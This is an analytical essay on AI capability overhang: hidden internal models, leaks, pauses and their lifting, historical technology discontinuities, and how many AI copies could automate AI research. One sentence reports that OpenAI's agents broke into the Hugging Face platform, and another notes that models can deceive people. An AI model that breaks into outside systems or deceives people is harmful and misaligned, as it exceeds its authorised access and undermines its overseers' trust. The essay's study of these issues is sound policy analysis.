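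The coincidence is better evidence about the labs' relative positions than about whether the frontier jumped. If both labs found weaknesses within a few months of each other, neither is likely to have been years ahead of the other in cryptography. The frontier may still have jumped if both labs improved at about the same time for a shared reason, such as larger models.

A rumour can also reveal that a problem has been solved before the result is announced, without revealing the method. OpenAI said it made its own attempt partly because it heard on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems that includes Navier–Stokes. Its agents had their solution by September 5, three weeks after Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough.

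Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour might have reached OpenAI, because he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. In an account quoted by Willison, he says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI has denied all the allegations. If OpenAI is right, a capable model and the news that someone else had succeeded were enough to produce its result.

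### How far behind the public and rivals are

The same events give a minimum for the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models. OpenAI had the Navier–Stokes model running by September 1 and still had not released it on October 6, at least five weeks later. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, five weeks corresponds to about 1.3 points. The actual gap was probably larger, because a lab can have a model for months before mentioning it, and OpenAI described this one as a step change. OpenAI also had the model before customers could use GPT-6 Astra, which it was then preparing to release.

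The gap can be wider for some skills than for others. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. Ordinary customers would then have up-to-date capabilities for most work but older ones for hacking.

Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, are further behind. Second Thoughts estimated in spring 2026 that they trailed the best American models by about eight months. The usual estimate was three to six months, but it relied mostly on benchmarks, where Chinese models do better than in everyday use. The lags convert as follows, using 14 ECI points and a tenfold rise in effective compute per year:

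| Lag | ECI points behind | Effective compute behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 3.2-fold |
| 8 months | 9.3 | 4.6-fold |

Developers who are eight months behind the public models are further behind the internal ones. If the leader holds a model back for five weeks, the gap is over nine months. Secrecy may also slow the trailing developers down. Second Thoughts says that Chinese developers appear to rely on American models, either by generating training data with them or by concentrating on areas where those models have succeeded. They can't generate data with a model they can't use, so delaying a release could increase their lag by more than the length of the delay.

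If the cryptographic discoveries date from autumn 2026 and other developers are eight or nine months behind, those developers could repeat them by about summer 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American labs are not the only ones doing research. The two companies had expected to move their own systems to newer cryptography in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

An unreleased model can also widen its owner's lead. In spring 2026, only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for general work. If a model speeds up research by a fifth and its owner keeps it internal for three months, the owner makes 3.6 months' progress while its rivals make three. If the model doubles the speed, the owner makes six. The frontier would advance faster, though not necessarily in a jump, and rivals would have further to catch up after every release.

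### Publication, staff and leaks

Leading American labs now rarely publish their technical advances, according to Second Thoughts, while Chinese companies still describe many of theirs in papers. Publishing less keeps methods from rivals and makes individual secrets harder to detect, because a lab's silence on one subject stands out only if the lab publishes on others. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

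Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them. Suppose each person who understands a method has a 1% chance every month of taking it to a rival. The chance that it stays secret for a year is 55% if five people know it, 9% if twenty do, and practically zero if a hundred do. A lab that wants to use a lot of slack at once will usually have to tell more people about it, which makes the secret harder to keep.

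This movement doesn't always help the labs that are behind. Second Thoughts describes key staff continuing to leave xAI, and repeats a report that several Google DeepMind engineers threatened to leave if the company made them stop using Claude. If talented people prefer to work where the best models are, they may carry more ideas to the leading labs than away from them.

A leak is most useful to a rival that can act on it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists could not test a copy until August 1949, partly because they first had to build reactors to produce plutonium. An AI lab that learns a competitor's training method may already have enough chips to use it in its next model. A Chinese lab that can't buy enough chips because of export controls might have to wait much longer.

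## What happens when a pause or limit is lifted

A Chinese lab that can't buy enough chips because of export controls still has its money, staff and algorithms. If the controls ended, it could use all of them as soon as the chips arrived. A pause on training would put every developer it covered in a similar position. The market argument relied on firms using each piece of slack once it became profitable, but a rule can forbid this even if everyone can see the slack and many firms want to use it.

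### Resuming or catching up

After a pause, a lab might resume progress at its old rate or catch up completely to where it would have been without the pause. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, who compared these two possibilities in 2023, suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had used the same amount of computation for a training run in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, capability depends mostly on chips, and a lab that has more of them after a pause can catch up.

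Labs are unlikely to catch up completely, because they learn by doing. A training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A lab that stops making new models also loses some of the revenue, staff and data those models would have brought in.

The outcome also depends on what the rule stops. If it stops only releases, labs can keep training and the frontier still advances. In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). Users got a powerful model back all at once, but withdrawing a finished model doesn't prevent a lab from developing the next one. That August, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).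 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, but most of the work on it was probably complete before the pause began. The pause was also too short and partial to test either model of what happens after a pause.

Finally, the rule has to end suddenly and completely, or developers have to find a way around it. AI Impacts lists several ways this could happen. A rule might expire on a fixed date, a court might find it illegal, or a government might repeal it after a rival's breakthrough.

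### How large the gap becomes

If hardware improves by a factor h each year during a pause and algorithms by a factor a, then after t years

gap in effective compute = (h × a)^t

Suppose hardware normally grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, which makes 7.5-fold growth in effective compute. With a tenfold gain again worth 15 ECI points, a two-year pause has these results:

| During the pause | Gap after two years | ECI points | Years of normal progress |
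|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms both continue | 56-fold | 26 | 2.0 |
| Hardware slows to 1.5-fold a year, algorithms continue | 20-fold | 20 | 1.5 |
| Only hardware continues | 6.25-fold | 12 | 0.9 |
| Hardware slows to 1.5-fold a year, algorithms stop | 2.25-fold | 5 | 0.4 |

The assumption about hardware is realistic for a leading lab. OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. Epoch AI notes that reaching 12 gigawatts in 2027 would mean growing 2.5-fold a year. Computing power would grow faster than that because newer chips do more computation per watt. However, OpenAI made this forecast without expecting a pause.

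Algorithms would probably keep improving under a limit on training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and estimates how many researchers could have developed under various caps. To slow algorithmic progress, a cap might have to be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. A rule that froze runs at their present size would therefore be closer to the 56-fold case than to the 6.25-fold one. However, some algorithms developed under the limit might show their benefits only in large runs, so labs would still have to test them after it was lifted.

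These gaps are upper limits on what a lab could gain on the first day. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes a model that helps estimate how much lost time a lab might recover. It covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, computing power quadruples every year, and quadrupling research computing doubles the speed of research. The research a lab completes between years u and v is therefore proportional to 2^v − 2^u, apart from the boost from its own improving models.

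At full speed, the lab needs 2^1.5 − 2^0, or about 1.83 units. Suppose it stops capability research for the first year and then returns to its usual share of a stock of chips that has grown fourfold. It finishes when

2^v − 2^1 = 1.83, so v ≈ 1.94 years

The climb takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the twelve-month pause delays the lab by about five months. This outcome falls between Stein-Perlman's two models. Capability never jumps in this calculation, because extra chips speed up research but don't replace it.

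A government can also spread the release over time. Suppose it has created the full 56-fold gap and raises the limit steadily until developers are back on their old trend:

| Time taken to lift the limit | ECI points gained per month | Pace compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 26 at once | – |
| 6 months | 5.5 | 5 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 3 times |
| 2 years | 2.2 | 2 times |

AI Impacts suggests raising a limit gradually instead of lifting it all at once. Even a six-month schedule would give testers a series of intermediate systems.

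### The search for historical examples

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, looked for technologies that had followed a clear trend, paused, and then grown rapidly back to the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and better inputs had to drive the recovery. Heninger searched several hundred graphs from the 21 case studies in the discontinuity investigation and from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. Heninger also considered products that governments had banned and later allowed again.

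The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and apart from a record in 1947, it didn't resume until 1963. Engines improved in the meantime, but private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and Heninger suspects that someone would have fitted a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

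The other cases fitted less well. Optical fibre and particle accelerators grew rapidly after pauses, but technical difficulties had caused those pauses. Heninger could find no comparable cost data for Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it ended in 1933 than before it began in 1920, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause.

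This evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. A case shows what follows a lifted pause only if an outside force stopped the technology, the technology's inputs kept improving in the meantime, and the force then ended completely. Heninger found too few cases like that to show how often catch-up follows.

Heninger offers three reasons for the shortage of examples:

- Governments rarely lift restrictions completely. Scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and when they resumed a year later, they did so under strict guidelines. But one study that Heninger cites found that only about 40% of policies that voters narrowly approved in state referendums were still in force after a few decades, so many rules do eventually go.
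- A ban drives away money and people. Investors might return quickly, but students who chose another career would not.
- A ban reduces demand for the inputs, so they improve more slowly. Very fast cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines, while AI is a major market for graphics chips.

The first reason makes a sudden release less likely, but it is not evidence about how fast progress would be if one happened. The other two would make the release smaller.

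In an online discussion of the study, a reader proposed the navies between the world wars as a better example. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty nearly stopped battleship construction until the limits lapsed in 1936. The US Navy then grew from about 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, and many of the new ships were aircraft carriers.

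Heninger found what seemed to be overhang in the American naval data and possibly the Italian, but not in the data for the other great powers. A naval-history blogger then persuaded Heninger that the data were unreliable, partly because they mixed warships with support vessels. The size of a navy also depends mainly on how much a country chooses to spend. The United States would have built many ships in a war with Japan even without a treaty, so the wartime growth is poor evidence of catch-up.

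The treaty is more useful for showing how countries behave under a limit. American designers got better performance out of each permitted ton, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan withdrew. A cap on training computation might similarly push labs to improve their algorithms faster than usual, and the gap would then exceed 56-fold.

Another reader objected that AI may be unlike most technologies because it depends heavily on one input, computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports this objection, since the only partial case of catch-up involved an engine that other customers were paying to improve. Some demand for AI chips would also continue during a pause on training, because frontier labs are not the only buyers and people would keep using existing models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been using a growing share of chips,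 and the larger that share gets, the more a pause would reduce demand.

### The proposals of 2026

A full pause would create the most slack. In June 2026, Anthropic called for leading labs to slow down or temporarily stop frontier development together, under effective verification. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that labs can train models covertly and that algorithmic advances are hard to detect from outside. Such an agreement could also end suddenly. Each lab would stop only because the others had, so if one were caught cheating, they might all resume work on the same day.

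More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter would not create any slack by itself because, as *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses, the signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet. The same tools could help a government lift a limit gradually, which would require measuring capability at every stage.

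*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes several kinds of limit. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. They would keep earning money and buying chips but could do almost no experiments, so the result would resemble the hardware-only case. They could also move the chips back to research as soon as the rule ended. A second option reserves, for example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for everything else.

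In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a lab's computing power that goes to capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example lab spends 64% on this research before the cap. If it returned from 15% to 64% overnight, its research computing would rise 4.3-fold. On Gan's assumption, research would then run about twice as fast. This alone would speed up progress rather than cause a sudden jump, but a jump is still possible if the lab puts the recovered chips into one much larger training run.

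Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies need time to make their models safe and outside evaluators need time to confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed in November that a significantly more capable frontier model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

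A waiting period creates a small overhang that labs keep using up and replacing. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a 60-day wait would put the model doing the research at most about 2.3 points further behind the best one, and a 90-day wait would put it at most about 3.5 points further behind. If the rule ended, labs would gain a slightly better research assistant. The overhang grows with the speed of progress, so if AI progressed ten times faster, a 60-day wait would hold back up to about 23 points.

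The delays are also modest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay exceeds the wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it stays short because research continues with the previous model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 3.5 to 5 months to the time before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. The two estimates are close, but they aren't independent because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

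In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the postponement, so when the run starts, it can use most of the improvements made in those weeks.

### Overhang as a reason not to pause

Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that developing AGI soon may be safer than developing it later, partly because there would be less unused computing power to make the transition sudden. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case in detail without fully endorsing it. Safety researchers can learn most from very capable systems, and governments tend to act only once they have seen what a technology does. It may therefore be worth giving up some time now to have more time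 once systems are very capable. A moratorium on large training runs would add time now but leave less at that later stage. Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure fits this argument poorly, since a sudden increase in chips would also enlarge the overhang.

The argument depends on how completely labs catch up and how far away the danger is. Suppose progress normally adds 13 ECI points a year, and a two-year pause begins today:

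| Dangerous level, above today's frontier | Arrival without a pause | With a pause and immediate, full catch-up | With a pause, then the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 40 points | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |

If progress fully catches up after the pause, the nearer danger arrives six months later, but testers get no intermediate systems before it. The more distant danger isn't delayed at all, and testers have one year with systems stronger than today's instead of three. The objection to pausing is very strong in that case. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, the pause delays both dangers by two years without skipping any intermediate systems. The actual outcome is probably somewhere between these two, so overhang reduces the benefit of a pause but doesn't necessarily cancel it.

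The extra time also has to be useful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, Amodei believes one or two more years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, losing access to intermediate systems for a while matters less now than it would have in 2023.

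A lab could use the slack to make itself safer. In Gan's model, a lab that starts a year late can repeat its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety research. One such policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. These percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on an assumed minimum productivity for safety research that nobody has measured. The lab would also have to move more slowly than it could while its rivals were free to use all their chips.

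Many people who oppose a pause have other reasons. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so large. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, but distinguishes this from adjusting the speed of development. Lifland, by contrast, favours an immediate pause on AI research and development to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. Under this plan, if talks with China failed and it kept racing, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

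A limit on training can also reduce that lead, because weaker developers can keep improving until they reach the limit. When the limit ends, more labs start from nearly the same position, and each has less reason to hold back. If the government lifts the limit because of a rival's breakthrough, it will also be under pressure to skip the gradual stages that would have given testers time.

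## Running many AI copies on existing chips

A lab that has just finished a large training run still has the chips it trained on, and it can start running copies of the new model on them the same day. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the lab can run a very large number of copies. Every new model therefore seems to come with its own overhang, whether or not its training followed a pause.

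### From one training run to 139,000 copies

For each token that a model processes, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters. During training they must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes roughly another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, while generating a token afterwards takes about 2N. In the time the run took, the same cluster could ideally generate

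6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out. If D is 20 trillion tokens and the run lasted 100 days, the cluster could generate 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 0.6 trillion a day. That is enough to run about 139,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as about 580,000 people with 40-hour weeks.

Real clusters run far fewer copies than their training speed would suggest. In training, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the text already exists. A running copy writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. Labs serve many copies together so that they can share each read, but each copy also needs memory for its own record of the text so far, called the KV cache. Suppose a machine has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the model fills 600. If each copy's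 cache takes 10 gigabytes, 40 copies fit. If the copies take on longer tasks and need 40 gigabytes each, only 10 fit, however fast the chips are.

*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that standard performance models overlook the limit on memory capacity. A chip running agents can run out of memory and so leave most of its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth unused. SemiAnalysis likewise finds that long agent conversations strain a chip's fast memory, so operators have to move part of the cache to slower storage. Communication between chips can also limit performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

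Agents also read files, web pages and test results, and each new token they read takes about as much arithmetic as one they write. With some invented but plausible handicaps, the number of copies falls quickly:

| Assumption | Copies writing 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| Ideal case | 139,000 |
| Chips do a quarter as much useful arithmetic as in training | 35,000 |
| Each copy reads nine new tokens for every one it writes | 14,000 |
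| Both | 3,500 |

In sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of parameters active for each token in both formulas, so it still cancels out. But the whole network has to fit in memory, which leaves less room for caches. If a lab uses sparsity to halve the active parameters and spends the same computation on twice as many training tokens, the ideal number of copies doubles to 278,000.

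Longer reasoning reduces the number of answers a cluster can finish, because each answer uses more tokens and the cluster's daily token output stays the same. At 500 tokens per answer, the ideal cluster produces 1.2 billion answers a day, and at 10,000 tokens it produces 60 million. Reinforcement learning can increase the number of copies. If it doubles the computation in a training run that still lasts 100 days, the lab needs a cluster twice as large, which can then run twice as many copies.

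*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates, from forecasts of memory-chip shipments from 2025 to 2027, that the industry's hardware from those years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees; the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. The comparison with employees counts only hours, and the quality of the work varies.

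### What the copies replace

AI Impacts describes an argument that such numbers imply a jump. Searching for a design that works should take more computation than training one system, and training one system takes more than running it. By the time the search succeeds, there must be enough hardware to do a great deal of training and run vast numbers of copies. The world could then go from having no human-level AI systems to having a huge number of them almost at once.

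AI Impacts replies that the new copies take the place of slightly worse ones. The chips were already running the previous model, so

gain in total work = gain in work per copy × gain in number of copies

If a new model does 20% more work per copy on the same chips, total work rises by 20%, whether the lab runs one copy or 139,000. If a new model is ten times more productive, and so useful that the lab moves five times as many chips to it, total work rises 50-fold. The extra copies make the jump five times larger, but the lab would have had no reason to move the chips without the tenfold improvement. AI Impacts accepts that human-level software would spread quickly if it arrived far ahead of existing programs, but that arrival would already be a discontinuity before anyone copied the software.

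This reply is convincing if the old copies were doing the same kind of work as the new ones, but weaker if they could not do that work without help. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, each of whom can supervise ten AI agents. It can use 10,000 agents for research, and the other 129,000 copies its chips can run add nothing to that work. If the next model can complete research projects unaided, the number of useful copies is limited by chips rather than supervisors and rises 14-fold, even if the model scores only slightly higher on benchmarks.

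The rise is much less sudden if each new model needs less supervision than the last. If a researcher can supervise 10 agents, then 30, then 90, the number of useful agents triples twice. When agents no longer need supervision, the number grows only by about half, from 90,000 to 139,000.

AI Impacts doubts that there is a sharp threshold at human level, because people differ widely in skill and an AI will overtake a given person on some tasks long before others. It would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some ability that matters everywhere. It also distrusts measures that start from zero, such as the number of research projects completed without human help. The first such project would be an infinite increase on that measure, but supervised agents and human researchers were already contributing to research progress more broadly. This is a good reason not to make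 much of the first unaided project, but research progress could still rise a lot if the thousandth followed within a day.

### How close models are to unaided research

In October 2026, models could do much of a research organization's work but not to the standard of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on Epoch AI's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with average scores of 65% against the standards Epoch AI expects of human work.

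A score of 65% could mean that every project still needs a person. If the missing 35% is spread over all the tasks, someone has to check and finish each one, and running more copies creates more checking. If it is concentrated in a few tasks, the lab can hand the rest over to the AI completely.

Labs are already using more copies before models reach the threshold. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the agents' work at the prices customers would pay. Growth this fast can't continue for long. If the agents started with 1% of OpenAI's computing power and every doubling needed twice as many chips, they would need all of it in less than seven months. The share of Anthropic's research that AI does with only high-level supervision has also risen sharply. If labs keep expanding their use of AI, much of the capacity for research copies will already be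 in use when a model first works unaided, and the jump at that point will be smaller. However, higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more output, and some of the increase may come from agents that think longer about the same problems.

### Copies that improve the next model

Copies that do AI research could use spare computing power to find better algorithms, which would get more out of the same chips. Astral Codex Ten quotes a 2023 example from Tom Davidson. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time human-level AI exists, because the easy improvements will be gone. But a lab that spent four months training the AI could run 100 million copies with a tenth of the same computing power. If their work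 added up perfectly, they would double efficiency in about two weeks, though Davidson gives a rounded figure of a month.

Research would speed up by less than the increase in the number of copies, because some steps have to wait for others and large groups duplicate effort. If the pace of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, 100 times as many researchers make it 10 times faster, but if it grows with the 0.3 power, they make it only about 4 times faster. In Davidson's model, progress does not become explosive if these losses are severe enough.

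Forethought's 2025 analysis separates two questions: how long the move from human-driven to AI-driven research takes, and how much faster progress is at the end of it. The transition starts when 1% more AI labour would speed up progress a tenth as much as 1% more human labour would, and ends when that ratio reaches nine tenths. Forethought thinks the transition could take from months to decades.

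Forethought expects the largest and most sudden change to come in software. In early 2025, leading labs had only a few hundred people working on software research, fewer than the 3,500 copies in even the most pessimistic case above. Automation could raise that number to the equivalent of millions. Estimates of the resulting speed-up range from 2- to 20-fold, but Forethought calls them very speculative. In chip design, specialists guessed that an AI designer thinking 100 times faster than people might make hardware progress 2 to 4 times faster over the following year. Chip production would speed up least at first, because new factories take years to build.

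Even a large speed-up in software has to pass through the roughly three months it takes to train a model. This delay prevents an instant explosion, but it can also collect many improvements into one step. Suppose algorithms normally become three times more efficient each year, and the lab's research speeds up overnight just as it begins a three-month wait for its next model. If that model could use everything the lab learned in the meantime, the result would be:

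| Speed of research | Gain in efficiency in three months | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3-fold | 0 |
| 2 times | 1.7-fold | 0.25 |
| 5 times | 3.9-fold | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 16-fold | 2.25 |
| 20 times | 243-fold | 4.75 |

At the upper end, this jump is larger than most in this field. In practice, a training run can't use discoveries that researchers make after it starts, so some would have to wait for the following model. Improvements to the later stages of training take much less time, and a lab could release those between the two models.

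The table also assumes that research speeds up overnight, but Forethought expects labs to automate it gradually, especially where tasks take a long time or offer little data to learn from. Software has an advantage on both counts because the work is entirely virtual and much of the data is already online. If the speed-up grew by the same factor every quarter and reached 10 times after two years, each quarter would bring only about a third more progress than the last. Testers would therefore notice the acceleration before it reached 10 times.

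### Experiments and customers need the same chips

A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect the copies to run out of useful work. AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need chips. Once the easy ideas have been found, each new one takes more experiments. The first few thousand copies might do all the work that is possible without another large experiment, and the rest would sit idle until that experiment finished. A chip that is running a copy also can't be used for experiments, so the best number of copies for a lab is well below the maximum.

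Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates leave it unclear how far thinking can replace experiments. But a lab can make every copy as good as its best one. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab matched the top employee, and their median answer was six times faster. Forethought also argues that a shortage of experiments would stop the copies from making progress only if it blocked every route to better AI, including extrapolation from small tests and better tools around existing models.

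The paper still gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. On a trend of tenfold growth a year, that would be five years of progress within a year.

There are faint signs of acceleration so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, five points above the previous record, which GPT-6 Astra had set about two months earlier. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months. They say AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but warn that the score is a single data point. A better training method found by people could raise the score in the same way.

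The number of AI copies that could run after a sudden breakthrough is growing fast. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Capacity grew by an average of about 14% a month, so this growth is not itself a sudden jump. But if it continues at this rate and a model that can do unaided research arrives a year later, there will be room for 4.6 times as many copies of it.

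Little of this capacity is idle during the present chip shortage. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so capacity for research copies has to come from customers or other research. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million a day. If customers would pay $10 per million tokens, a lab gives up $43 a day in revenue, or about $16,000 a year, for each copy it moves to research.

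That price is high if a researcher still has to correct the model's drafts, but very low if the model can do the researcher's job. A lab might therefore move chips to research quite suddenly once a model can work alone. Since the copies are identical, they would all become worth running at about the same time, although each additional copy would contribute less.

Customers may not always want so much of the capacity. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware in their forecast served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Falling prices would close some of this gap without idling more chips, because the same hardware would bring in less revenue. But if demand falls short, labs will be able to run research copies on the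 unused chips without turning customers away.

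## How often other technologies have jumped

The history of other technologies gives a starting estimate of how likely AI is to jump, which an argument that it could jump doesn't provide. The main evidence is AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuities, which covers 38 trends in 21 areas.

### How AI Impacts chose and measured the trends

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. Some came from Facebook and Quora, and others from image searches for graphs with sudden rises. AI Impacts also appealed to the public, offering between $50 and $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The researchers never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions, and for many they found no suitable data.

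The researchers assumed each trend was linear or exponential unless the data very clearly had another shape, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. To extrapolate, they used the average rate between two earlier records instead of fitting a line through all of them. A researcher then judged whether the earlier records formed a clear enough trend for each discontinuity to count as robust.

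This judgment removed most of the cases:

| Size of discontinuity | All | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 14 |

Ten events caused the 14 large robust discontinuities, because one event can break records on several metrics. According to AI Impacts, 12 of the 38 trends had at least one such discontinuity, and the average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of a large jump in the next ten years and a 5% chance in the next fifty. Yet these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

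The figures are best read as loose upper bounds, since people suggested these technologies because their progress looked abrupt. The researchers may also have missed some jumps because they studied only part of the history of some trends, but this error is smaller. Grace also reports that the team found many discontinuities where it wasn't particularly looking for them, and that she ended up thinking jumps were more common than she had previously thought.

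### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a discontinuity that seemed big.

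To compare this with AI Impacts' results, Sempere assumed that a third of the big discontinuities would turn out to be large and robust. That gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. Excluding printing, the big discontinuities came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. This is a rate of about 1% a year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate.

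The match is weaker evidence than it looks. If the count starts from the first mention of each technology, the average wait is 1,055 years and the combined rate falls to about 0.01%. The one-third assumption is also a guess, though a reasonable one. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the team had already studied eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of those as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three.

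Sempere's quick judgments can also be wrong about particular cases. The list includes the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips, as a possible big discontinuity, but a reader pointed out that computation per dollar had improved at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959.

### Ten events and their causes

AI Impacts' ten events fall into three rough groups:

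| Apparent cause | Event | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold passed | First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| | Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | 1,335 |
| | First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 |
| | First intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 |
| Spending concentrated on one feature | Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | about 9,000 |
| | *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 400 |
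| | Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 |
| | George Washington Bridge, 1931 | over 100 |
| New physics | Atomic bomb, 1945 | about 7,000 |
| | YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor, 1987 | 140 |

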